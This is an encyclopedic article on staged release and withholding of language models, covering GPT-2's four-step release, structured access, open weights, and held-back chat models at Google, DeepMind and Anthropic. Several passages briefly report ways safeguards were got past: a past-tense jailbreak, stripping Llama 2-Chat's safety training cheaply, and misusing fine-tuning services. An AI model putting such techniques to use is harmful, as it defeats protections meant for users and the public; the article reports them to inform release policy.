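# Staged release and withholding of powerful language models, from GPT-2 and GPT-4 to 2026

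## What releasing a language model in stages means

A large language model is a program that produces text, and often computer code, in reply to what a user types. Its developer decides who gets a new model, when, and with which functions. Staged release means making the model available in planned steps, by size, user group or function, with time to learn between steps. Withholding means keeping a finished model from the public, whether or not the developer or chosen partners use it. The American company OpenAI started a debate about staged release in 2019, when it published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. It later adopted a policy of iterative deployment, releasing successive models so that the company and society learn from each before the next.

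### How developers make a model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, called the model weights, are billions or trillions of learned numbers, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main phases of training. In pre-training, the developer has the network predict the next word in a very large amount of text, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the network further on chosen examples and rewards the answers that human raters prefer, until the model behaves like a useful assistant and declines harmful requests.

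A language model acquires its abilities, such as translating a poem or finding a bug in a program, through training rather than from code that engineers write. These abilities are spread across the network in a form that researchers cannot yet read reliably, so the developer has to discover them by trying the model out. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do through better prompts, tools or further training. The capability overhang is the set of abilities that a model already has at release but nobody has yet found.

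Laboratory tests miss faults in the same way. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense. In another experiment, models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They scored about as well on standard benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have missed the problem. If laboratory tests caught every fault, developers could fix them all before release and would have much less reason to release a model in stages.

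### The range of release options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) looks at releases from 2018 to 2022 and arranges the options for releasing a model in six levels. The levels differ in who can use the model and in what the developer can monitor and undo. Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) adopts this approach and calls the choice between open and closed, which is how public argument often frames release, a false dichotomy.

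| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | What the developer can undo | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | The developer's staff, or some of them | All use | Everything, since no outsider has the model | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | A widening group, or the public with a limited version | Depends on the form of each step | Later steps; earlier ones only if the weights stayed in-house | GPT-2 |
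| Hosted | People who use the developer's own website or app | Accounts and exchanges | Any user's access, or the whole service | Midjourney's image generator |
| API | Customers whose own software sends requests to the model | Accounts, volume and content of requests | Any customer's access, any function, or the whole service | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the files and enough computing power | Almost nothing | Nothing that people have already downloaded | DeepSeek's R1 |
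| Fully open | The same people, who also get the training data and code | Almost nothing | Nothing that people have already downloaded | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

An API (application programming interface) lets customers use a model on the developer's computers without receiving its weights. People ordinarily use "open source" for both of the last two rows, but most models with that label come without their training data and are more accurately called "open-weight".

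Staged release fits a little awkwardly in this list because it is a sequence of the other options. One interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) described going through the full range, from research papers to an API and finally to the weights. Solaiman classes each system by its original form of release, so GPT-2 counts as staged even though anyone can download it now. A developer can also combine several of the levels with gating, which means selecting who gets access. Gating works best when the model stays on the developer's machines, because people who receive files can pass them on. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch.

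The largest step in the range is from API access to downloadable weights. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that the host of a model can monitor how people use it, limit the rate of requests, cut off abusers, update the safeguards and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Removing the safeguards from a copy is also cheap. Toh and Jain cite a team that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. A safety test of the original model is therefore weak evidence that altered versions are safe.

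Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The statement carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open models itself. They qualify it by adding that the largest models take so much computing power and skill to run and retrain that the danger of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Hosting sites can also delete their copies, which stops many casual users, though not someone who has already saved the files. The research agenda in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes tools for tracing harmful models in circulation, on the ground that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public.

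A developer that withholds a model's weights and offers access only through an API still cannot reverse every effect of release. Other developers can train their own models on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, and shutting off the API does not remove the outputs they have already collected. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

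### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues for a middle option between releasing a model in full and withholding it. Structured access means offering a model only through an interface that the developer can monitor, restrict and switch off. The argument starts from the fact that a trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. Handing over the file lets people use the tool without limits, but a developer who keeps the file can still allow some uses and block others.

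This requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Some are built into the software, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, and others are procedural, such as vetting customers or limiting how many requests each may send. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping the use controls by retraining the model or building a copy of it.

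OpenAI's GPT-3 was Shevlane's early example. The company allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage, forbade others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones, such as social media posts, case by case. It could enforce these rules by monitoring customers' use and blocking those who broke them, and it could change the rules later.

A developer might try to get the same result by publishing a model with something missing. Researchers at Microsoft did roughly this with a chatbot, DialoGPT, leaving out the last piece of code needed to produce text because they worried about offensive replies. Users could either get no text at all or find substitute code online and have the full chatbot. Shevlane concludes that no level of partial disclosure allows good uses while preventing bad ones, because people who know enough to use a technology well also know enough to misuse it.

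The formal terms of release alone do not determine how many people can use a model in practice. Solaiman returned to this point with colleagues in *Beyond Release* (2025), which treats access as also a matter of resources, ease of use and usefulness. Free weights are of little use to someone without the hardware to run them. An easy interface can let people with few computer skills, including malicious people, use the same model.

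### Four things a developer can stage

A developer can release a language model in stages by separately varying its size, who can use it, which functions are available and what safeguards apply. For example, a company might give every customer a new model on the first day but hold back its ability to read images.

A developer can stage a release by model size, training several versions and publishing the smaller ones first because it believes they are less useful for abuse. Shevlane calls this "a very imprecise method", since a smaller model is generally worse at everything, including legitimate uses. If the developer publishes the weights at each stage, it cannot reverse any of the releases, so Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access.

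Access usually begins with internal deployment, the developer's own use of a model it has not released. Outside testers come next, then perhaps a small share of customers. The last stage is general availability, when any ordinary customer can use the model. Some developers also separately offer trusted access, with fewer restrictions, to users they have vetted, such as security teams.

**Functions.** The same model can do very different things depending on what the developer connects to it. GPT-3's API at first allowed only queries, and fine-tuning by customers came later. One reason to hold back fine-tuning is safety. Toh and Jain cite researchers who used a closed model's own fine-tuning service to strip its safety training, although a provider can at least detect such an attempt and revoke the customer's access. Tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs, raise a different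 problem, because a system that acts for long periods without anyone checking its steps can be much riskier than an equally capable one that only answers questions.

**Safeguards** include refusal training, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and account monitoring. A developer can start with strict limits and relax them as it gains experience, or tighten them if problems appear. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies launched models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. A developer can reliably adjust safeguards after launch only if the model runs on its own machines, since people who run a downloaded copy can ignore the update.

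### Testing and disclosure

Much of the testing before a release and between stages is red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. Unlike a fixed benchmark, a red team can follow up promising leads as it tests a particular model. Its results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model has. Finding no problems is weak evidence of safety, particularly if the testers had little time or limited access. The developer then describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards in a published report called a system card.

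*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure and found that seven tell the public the stages of a model's release. Five of the 13 had published the weights of their flagship model, and the other eight offered theirs only through an interface. Google, one of the seven, describes a process that "may start with testing internally" and then move to trusted outside testers, a small portion of its users, and further countries and languages, with extra testing before anyone under 18 gets a product. Its statement gives no durations and no measurable condition for moving from one stage to the next.

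The index also records other gaps in what companies disclose, which make a staged release even harder to judge from outside. Only four of the 13 companies evaluated their model's risks before release and reported the results when they released it. None gave detailed usage figures for its flagship model, so outsiders have little evidence for checking what a company learned between stages. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, though some of that fall may be because Wan and colleagues made the test stricter and kept only nine indicators unchanged.

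### The central trade-off

Holding a model back, or widening access slowly, keeps more mistakes reversible and gives the developer time to find them. It also makes people wait for the benefits, keeps outside researchers from examining the model, and leaves a few companies to decide who may use a powerful technology. Solaiman places this tension between sharing power and limiting harm at the core of every release decision. Shevlane accepts the concern about power but argues that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. Delay also postpones the discovery of faults that appear only when large numbers of people use a model for their own purposes, and a developer that spends longer on testing may lose customers to a faster competitor. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts the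 gap at only a few months. Such a short gap limits how long one company can keep an ability out of general use by withholding its model.

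## GPT-2 in 2019: released size by size

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue a short opening for a page or more, often coherently. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Researchers in the field usually shared such materials. Hugh Zhang wrote in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that no AI lab had previously refused to do so citing safety.

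OpenAI said it worried that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam. The model was not yet dependable for any of these uses. It wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI called the decision to withhold the model an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but argued that withholding it would limit how many groups did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

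### Four releases in nine months

In its February announcement, OpenAI promised a further public discussion in six months but gave no schedule for releasing the larger versions. OpenAI first used the term "staged release" in an update it added in May.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the released model | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes; a simple detector of machine-written text |
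| August | 774 million | A report on the release so far; a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report; a stronger detector |

OpenAI at first reported the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, so those numbers appear in older accounts. In May it also began sharing the two largest versions privately with selected research partners.

Each release decision depended partly on what other people could already do. When OpenAI released the second model, it believed many others could train something similar. It judged the risk of misuse higher than for the smallest model but well below the full model's. It also weighed how easily each size produced coherent text, how much people wanted the model for good purposes, and how it had seen the models used so far. It did not publish a threshold that would have stopped the next release.

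The main record of what the company learned is its own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019). The report explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to study a smaller model before deciding on a larger one. Several of the outside partners were co-authors.

### Did readers believe the text?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the non-profit Politiwatch tested whether people found GPT-2's news stories credible. In their first study, they had each of the three larger versions continue a real *New York Times* article from its opening paragraphs 20 times, then kept the most readable three or four continuations from each. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. They found the two largest versions' stories credible around 75% of the time, statistically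 similar to the real article. In August OpenAI reported a somewhat wider gap in one group of readers, with 72% finding GPT-2's stories credible against 83% for the real article, and said the results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

These figures apply better to a propagandist with staff than to a fully automated spam operation, because a person had picked the best stories. Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second study without the hand-picking. OpenAI used each model to generate 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed advertisements and other stray text. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

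The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full one. The difference between the two larger models was not statistically significant, though the full model's best stories scored higher than the 774-million model's best. Many readers had trouble following a story, and one noticed that it described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected "fake news", but nobody said they thought a machine had written it. Solaiman and colleagues found that people often explained away the errors they noticed because the story seemed plausible overall.

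OpenAI cited the small gain from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters as a reason to release the full model. This is fair evidence about the effect of the final step, since the 774-million version was already public, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the full model was in absolute terms. Everyone in the second study read a GPT-2 story, so the study has no score for human writing to compare with, and all the stories came from one opening sentence. Kreps and McCain also expected the difference between the two largest models to become statistically significant with more respondents.

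### Could software detect it?

OpenAI's first detector looked at how often words and pairs of words appeared. Half the test samples were machine-written, so guessing would have scored 50%. The detector was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model and 74% on text from the largest. When OpenAI limited GPT-2 to the 40 most likely candidates for each word, the scores rose to 97% and 93%. Small changes in how someone ran the model could make its text much harder to detect. Fine-tuning could too, and accuracy fell to 76% after OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews.

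The November detector used RoBERTa, a language model built to analyse text rather than write it. It identified the full model's output with about 95% accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues found that it worked best when they trained it on output from the larger models and on text generated with varied ways of choosing words. Accuracy was lower on short texts and passed 90% only at around 70 English words.

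A detector with 95% accuracy would wrongly flag many human-written posts on a website where few posts are machine-written. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 posts come from a machine and that the detector errs 5% of the time in each direction. It would catch 95 of the machine-written posts but also flag 495 that people wrote, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. It recommended combining detectors with human judgment and information about the accounts, such as how quickly they post.

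### Looking for misuse

OpenAI watched public forums, including ones with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, and consulted security experts. It found people discussing misuse, mostly after the press coverage in February, but this discussion had declined by mid-May. The people involved generally showed little technical understanding. By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". It found some discussion of spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was writing the code for it.

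This is reasonable evidence about amateurs and moderately skilled programmers who talk in public, but poor evidence about intelligence services and organised criminals. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that such groups are very hard to observe, that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to them, and that several governments had experimented with language models including GPT-2. The search also took place while the full 1.5-billion-parameter model was mostly unavailable, so a lack of misuse in the spring of 2019 is weak evidence of what people would have done with it.

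Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, one of the partners, tested what a determined group could do by fine-tuning GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist. The fine-tuned models used each ideology's vocabulary and produced mostly consistent propaganda, with occasional lapses. One far-right model's output attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to attacks on Islam. In a small test, an existing detector called Grover missed most of the fine-tuned models' text. But it almost never flagged human writing as machine-written, so even one or two percent of an account's posts being flagged would be grounds for suspicion.

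The University of Oregon was developing tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying detection after fine-tuning. OpenAI ran its own bias tests, reading at least 100 continuations of each prompt. GPT-2 tended, for example, to describe "the criminal" as a man and to associate "God" with Christianity. The two largest models barely differed on these tests, so bias gave the company little reason to hold back the larger one.

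These partnerships gave some outsiders access. Under the template contract, a partner reported to OpenAI every four weeks and showed it any manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Negotiating each agreement took a lot of work, and Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once for access to several models.

### Publicity and blocked research

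Many academics thought the February announcement was a publicity stunt. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, so many articles about an AI too dangerous to release appeared on the same day. The researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the large model's results early while no researcher he knew of had. OpenAI replied that it had never said this particular model was known to be dangerous, only that it was unsure. The announcement did say this, but the headlines were much less careful, and OpenAI had contributed to them by presenting a new model and a general warning together.

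Zhang accepted that misuse was a real concern but thought withholding GPT-2 was a mistake. He distinguished physically destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but people who know how easily a photograph can be faked are harder to fool. He argued that wide access to GPT-2 would similarly make people more sceptical. He also argued that secrecy would prevent other researchers from checking and building on OpenAI's work, though he allowed for a short delay with a fixed release date. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, challenged the assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

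A related complaint was that defenders needed the model. Vanya Cohen, who had just finished a master's degree at Brown University, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. OpenAI's results only partly support this. RoBERTa, which was already public, detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 model of equal size did. To train a detector, researchers mainly needed samples of the large model's writing, which OpenAI had published in May. But they needed the weights to see how the full model would write after an attacker had fine-tuned it.

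### Others build copies

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) that a copy of the model would cost about $50,000 in rented computing over a month, and perhaps twice that after trial and error. He expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months, which would give people time to prepare, much as security researchers warn a software maker before publishing a flaw. But a foreign government could easily spend $100,000 on a disinformation campaign, while many of the people trying to resist it could not. Howard declined to say whether releasing or withholding the model was right.

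Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, made the first well-known attempt to replicate GPT-2. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) describes about 200 hours of work, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of spending, with Google providing the expensive computing for free. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone persuaded him not to, but kept it private after discussions with OpenAI and other researchers.

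His copy was far weaker than the original. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) compares the two on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On one standard test, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and the copy scored 109.47. Leahy doubted that the copy wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He thought the faults would be easy to fix, but the right hardware and a published description had not quite been enough to reproduce GPT-2.

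Two Brown University students succeeded in replicating GPT-2 in August. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reported training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, close to Howard's estimate. Neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington, and got scores similar to GPT-2's on most tests. They then published the weights, arguing that many other people could replicate the model too.

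A model roughly as strong as the full GPT-2 was public by 29 August, when MIT Technology Review reported on it. That was about six months after the announcement and nearly ten weeks before OpenAI released its own on 5 November (Synced, *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model*, 2019). By August, more than five groups had privately told OpenAI of copies, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. The delay therefore kept a full-strength model from the public for around six months, partly because some who could have published one chose not to, but it did very little to restrict access in the last ten weeks. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that larger models were already out and said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a complete example of a staged release.

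### The dispute of 2025

Six years later, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's intellectual work about as well as they can, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, developers could only practise for the jump by treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI gave GPT-2 as the example. It now expected gradual progress, and gave that as its reason for iterative deployment.

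Miles Brundage, who helped plan the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, called this a rewriting of history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, and that many security experts had thanked it for the caution. The staged release did not depend on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

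The documents from 2019 favour Brundage's account of the motive. OpenAI's stated reasons were spam, fake news and impersonation, all of which a modest text generator might make cheaper. Those concerns would apply whether AI progressed smoothly or in jumps. The staged release was also partly practice. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of handling high-stakes research before it built AGI. But accumulating examples fits gradual progress at least as well as a sudden leap.

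Brundage's account simplifies one part of the history. In February OpenAI said it was not releasing the trained model, and it did not describe a sequence of releases until May. MIT Technology Review called this a revised stance. Because OpenAI published the weights at each step, it had to search forums for misuse and could not have withdrawn a model if it had found any.

Whether the caution was excessive is harder to settle. With hindsight, the full model looks like a small improvement on the 774-million-parameter version, and Nolan describes its longer outputs as often drifting into gibberish. But in February OpenAI did not have the Cornell comparison or the results of its monitoring, and it was open about its uncertainty. A short delay seems reasonable given what it knew then. The final ten weeks of delay are much harder to justify, because a comparable model was already public and researchers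 without $50,000 to spend on computing had waited long enough for the original.

Brundage objected more to the lesson OpenAI drew. He thought the 2025 account made concerns seem alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and called that "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a blog post by thezvi, similarly warns against concluding that OpenAI merely looked silly over GPT-2 without working out exactly why the decision was a mistake. The absence of visible harm cannot settle whether it was a mistake, since OpenAI was looking for harm from a model that most people did not yet have.

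## Google and Anthropic before March 2023: chat models held back

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, at least two competitors already had working chat systems that the public could not use. Google had announced LaMDA in May 2021. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, had trained the first version of its assistant, Claude, in spring 2022. Both companies cited safety as one reason for waiting, and both began releasing chat systems within four months of ChatGPT's launch.

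### What Google and DeepMind had built

Google announced LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) in May 2021. It fine-tuned the model on conversations that people had rated for sense, interest, safety and factual support. Google warned that a model trained on human writing can absorb the prejudices in that writing and repeat hateful or misleading statements. DeepMind, then a separate laboratory under Google's parent company, Alphabet, was also building large models.

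| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters | Outside access before March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | May 2021 | 137 billion | Small trials in an app, from August 2022 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | None |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion | None |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | None |
| Sparrow | DeepMind | September 2022 | 70 billion | Paid raters only |

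Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM were general text models rather than chatbots. Their developers described them as research models that needed more work on safety and fairness before anyone built products on them. Alongside Gopher, DeepMind published a list of 21 risks from language models, including discrimination, leaks of private information and false medical advice. Gopher's documentation dates the model to December 2020, so DeepMind had it for about a year before announcing it.

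Sparrow was DeepMind's attempt to turn Chinchilla into a safe chatbot. It could look up evidence with Google Search, and DeepMind trained it to follow 23 rules, such as not pretending to be human. Raters who tried to trick it into breaking a rule succeeded 8% of the time. When people asked factual questions, it gave a plausible answer backed by evidence 78% of the time. That rate was good for 2022, but a search company could hardly present Sparrow to the public as reliable.

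Google and DeepMind withheld these models but published a great deal about how they made them. The Chinchilla paper showed that developers had been building models too large and training them on too little text. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and took about the same amount of computing to train, but it performed better because DeepMind trained it on more than four times as much text. Any competitor could apply this finding. Withholding the models therefore prevented their misuse but did much less to slow the field.

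In August 2022, Google opened an app called AI Test Kitchen to small groups of people in the United States. It was the company's only outside trial that resembled a staged release. The app offered LaMDA in three narrow exercises: describing an imagined place, breaking a goal into smaller tasks, and chatting about dogs, with the model returning to dogs if the user changed the subject. These restrictions limited both the damage LaMDA could do and what Google could learn from the trial. Users couldn't ask for a school essay, legal advice or a computer program, the kinds of things people asked ChatGPT for within days of its release.

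### Google's reasons for waiting

Google's executives defended the delay at a staff meeting in December 2022, after an employee asked whether ChatGPT was a "missed opportunity". The Verge (2022), citing CNBC, reported that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, said Google's models were just as capable but the technology was too immature for users, because chatbots could be biased or abusive and made things up. Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* quotes Dean as saying that Google faced more "reputational risk" from wrong information and so was moving "more conservatively than a small startup".

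Google wanted to protect its reputation as an accurate source of information, according to TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times*. The same month, James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, spoke at a conference about "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges". Curry (2022), in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*, added that careless launches might prompt regulators to step in. LaMDA had already embarrassed the company in June 2022, when Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly called it sentient. Google fired him in July.

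Commercial caution could explain most of Google's reluctance to release its chat models, even without any concern for public safety. Advertising in and around search brought in more than half of Alphabet's revenue in 2022. A chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for adverts, and each answer took more computing than a page of links. Google also had far more to lose from a false answer than OpenAI, whose users expected an experiment.

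In their statements, the executives did not distinguish between protecting users and protecting the brand, and perhaps they did not in their own thinking either, since inventing facts is bad for both. Google's next actions are better evidence of its motives.

### ChatGPT and the rush to respond

OpenAI launched ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, according to Fortune, and presented it as a fairly modest "research preview". The underlying model, GPT-3.5, was already widely used by OpenAI's API customers, which is probably why OpenAI saw no need for a large new round of safety testing. The main novelty was a free chat window that needed no technical skill. Over a million people signed up in five days.

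Google responded by creating a fast track, called the "green lane", to get AI products through its internal safety and ethics checks sooner. On 6 February 2023 Pichai announced Bard, a chatbot running on a smaller version of LaMDA, one day before Microsoft showed a new version of its Bing search engine with an OpenAI model inside. Google's advertisement showed a Bard answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers pointed out that another telescope had taken one in 2004. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February, after the mistake became news.

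Google rushed the announcement of Bard more than its release. It first gave Bard to trusted testers, then opened a waiting list in the United States and the United Kingdom on 21 March. This staged release, by user group and country, was still much faster than Google had planned.

In February, Bard still invented facts, the problem Pichai and Dean had described in December, but the competition had changed. This suggests that the fear of misinforming people had not been enough on its own to hold Google back, and that Google accepted the risk to its reputation once waiting looked riskier. A more charitable reading is that, after millions of people had begun using ChatGPT, one more unreliable chatbot added less harm than the first would have done. Both readings can be true, but the second does not explain why Google needed a faster safety review.

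Google's earlier restraint may have slowed OpenAI too. In a comment on *GPT-4*, a post by Robert_AIZI (2023), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that GPT-4 had not appeared in 2020 or the first half of 2021 because OpenAI was busy turning GPT-3 into a product and had no real competition. Everyone else with a comparable model was keeping it private. This is an outsider's inference, and Gwern found the further delay in 2021 and 2022 harder to explain. If he was right, companies that withheld their models reduced the pressure on one another until one of them stopped withholding.

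### The first Claude

In *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, Anthropic said it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and "decided to prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments". It said it had begun offering Claude to outsiders once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. In April 2022, Anthropic's researchers published a paper on training a helpful and harmless chat assistant, which supports the spring date.

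Anthropic waited out of concern about competition rather than any particular misuse. It wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It also tried to be careful about demonstrating advanced abilities, even privately, because showing that something is possible can be enough to make competitors attempt it.

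Anthropic could have avoided the problem by not building such a model, but it argued that safety research needed one. It wrote that some safety methods work only on large models. It gave the example of Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Some dangers might also appear only in systems close to human ability. But building powerful models to study them may also speed up the release of dangerous technology. Anthropic called this a difficult trade-off and did not claim to have a rule for settling it.

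Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4. Companies such as Notion and Quora had tried it in the preceding months, and other businesses could now request access. Anthropic had by then kept Claude from the public for most of a year, though the March version may have differed from the one it had the previous spring. It opened a website for the general public in July, with Claude 2.

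The timing of Claude's first limited release is also consistent with the possibility that Anthropic may have wanted to attract investors. A commenter on *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, a forum discussion of the document, recalled that the release came about two months after the bankruptcy of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had been Anthropic's biggest funder, and about a month before Google invested $300 million. Another participant asked what purpose a public release could serve except to intensify the race, and thought Anthropic should say so if the purpose was to pay for research. The dates come from the commenter's memory and do not establish a motive, but a company that needs new investors has an obvious reason to show them a product, and Anthropic's explanation does not rule that out.

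### Delay as a costly signal

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner used Claude as a case study in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. They asked how a government or company can make others believe what it says about its intentions for AI. Their answer was costly signals, meaning statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it fails to keep its word. They described four kinds:

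- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test every model.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start and cannot be recovered, as when a developer builds expensive testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall in the future, for example through continuing inspections.
- Reducible costs are also paid at the start, but the sender can earn them back over time, as with research into models that are easier to interpret.

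The three researchers classed Claude's delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up future revenue it could not get back. They wrote that Anthropic, by waiting until another company had a similar product, showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. They believed Anthropic meant to encourage better industry norms rather than win a larger market share later.

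Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared this with the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4. Researchers interested in the model's risks had received the card well, but the three thought it had largely failed as a wider sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because ChatGPT's launch four months earlier had overshadowed it. They gave Google's green lane as an example of the launch's effect on competitors, and compared the result to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. Competitors treated ChatGPT as a reason to hurry, though OpenAI had not intended it as a message about safety.

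A company will delay a model if it values not starting a race more than what it would gain by releasing the model now, after subtracting any damage to its existing business. If that net gain was large, the delay shows that the company valued not starting a race even more. If it was close to zero or negative, a company with no concern about races would have delayed too, so the delay is not evidence of concern. Google's net gain may have been negative in 2022, because a release could have damaged its reputation and advertising business. Anthropic had no search business to protect and needed money, so its delay is better evidence that it was sincerely concerned about a race, provided that Claude was good enough to sell at the time.

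Signals can also be faked. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists "fakeability" among the features that decide whether a signal works, meaning how easily someone can send the signal without doing what it stands for. A delay like Anthropic's is easy to fake, because few outsiders could see it while it was happening and the company described it publicly only when it was about to sell Claude. Any company could claim afterwards that it had held a model back out of caution. A dated promise made in advance would have been easier to check and more damaging to break.

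### The quarrel between Altman and Toner

Toner, a researcher at Georgetown, also sat on the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, so in the report a director of OpenAI was praising a competitor's restraint and criticising OpenAI's own launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected in an email that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight", according to a *New York Times* account relayed in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI’s Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*. He said the report put the company at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended the report as academic work on policy.

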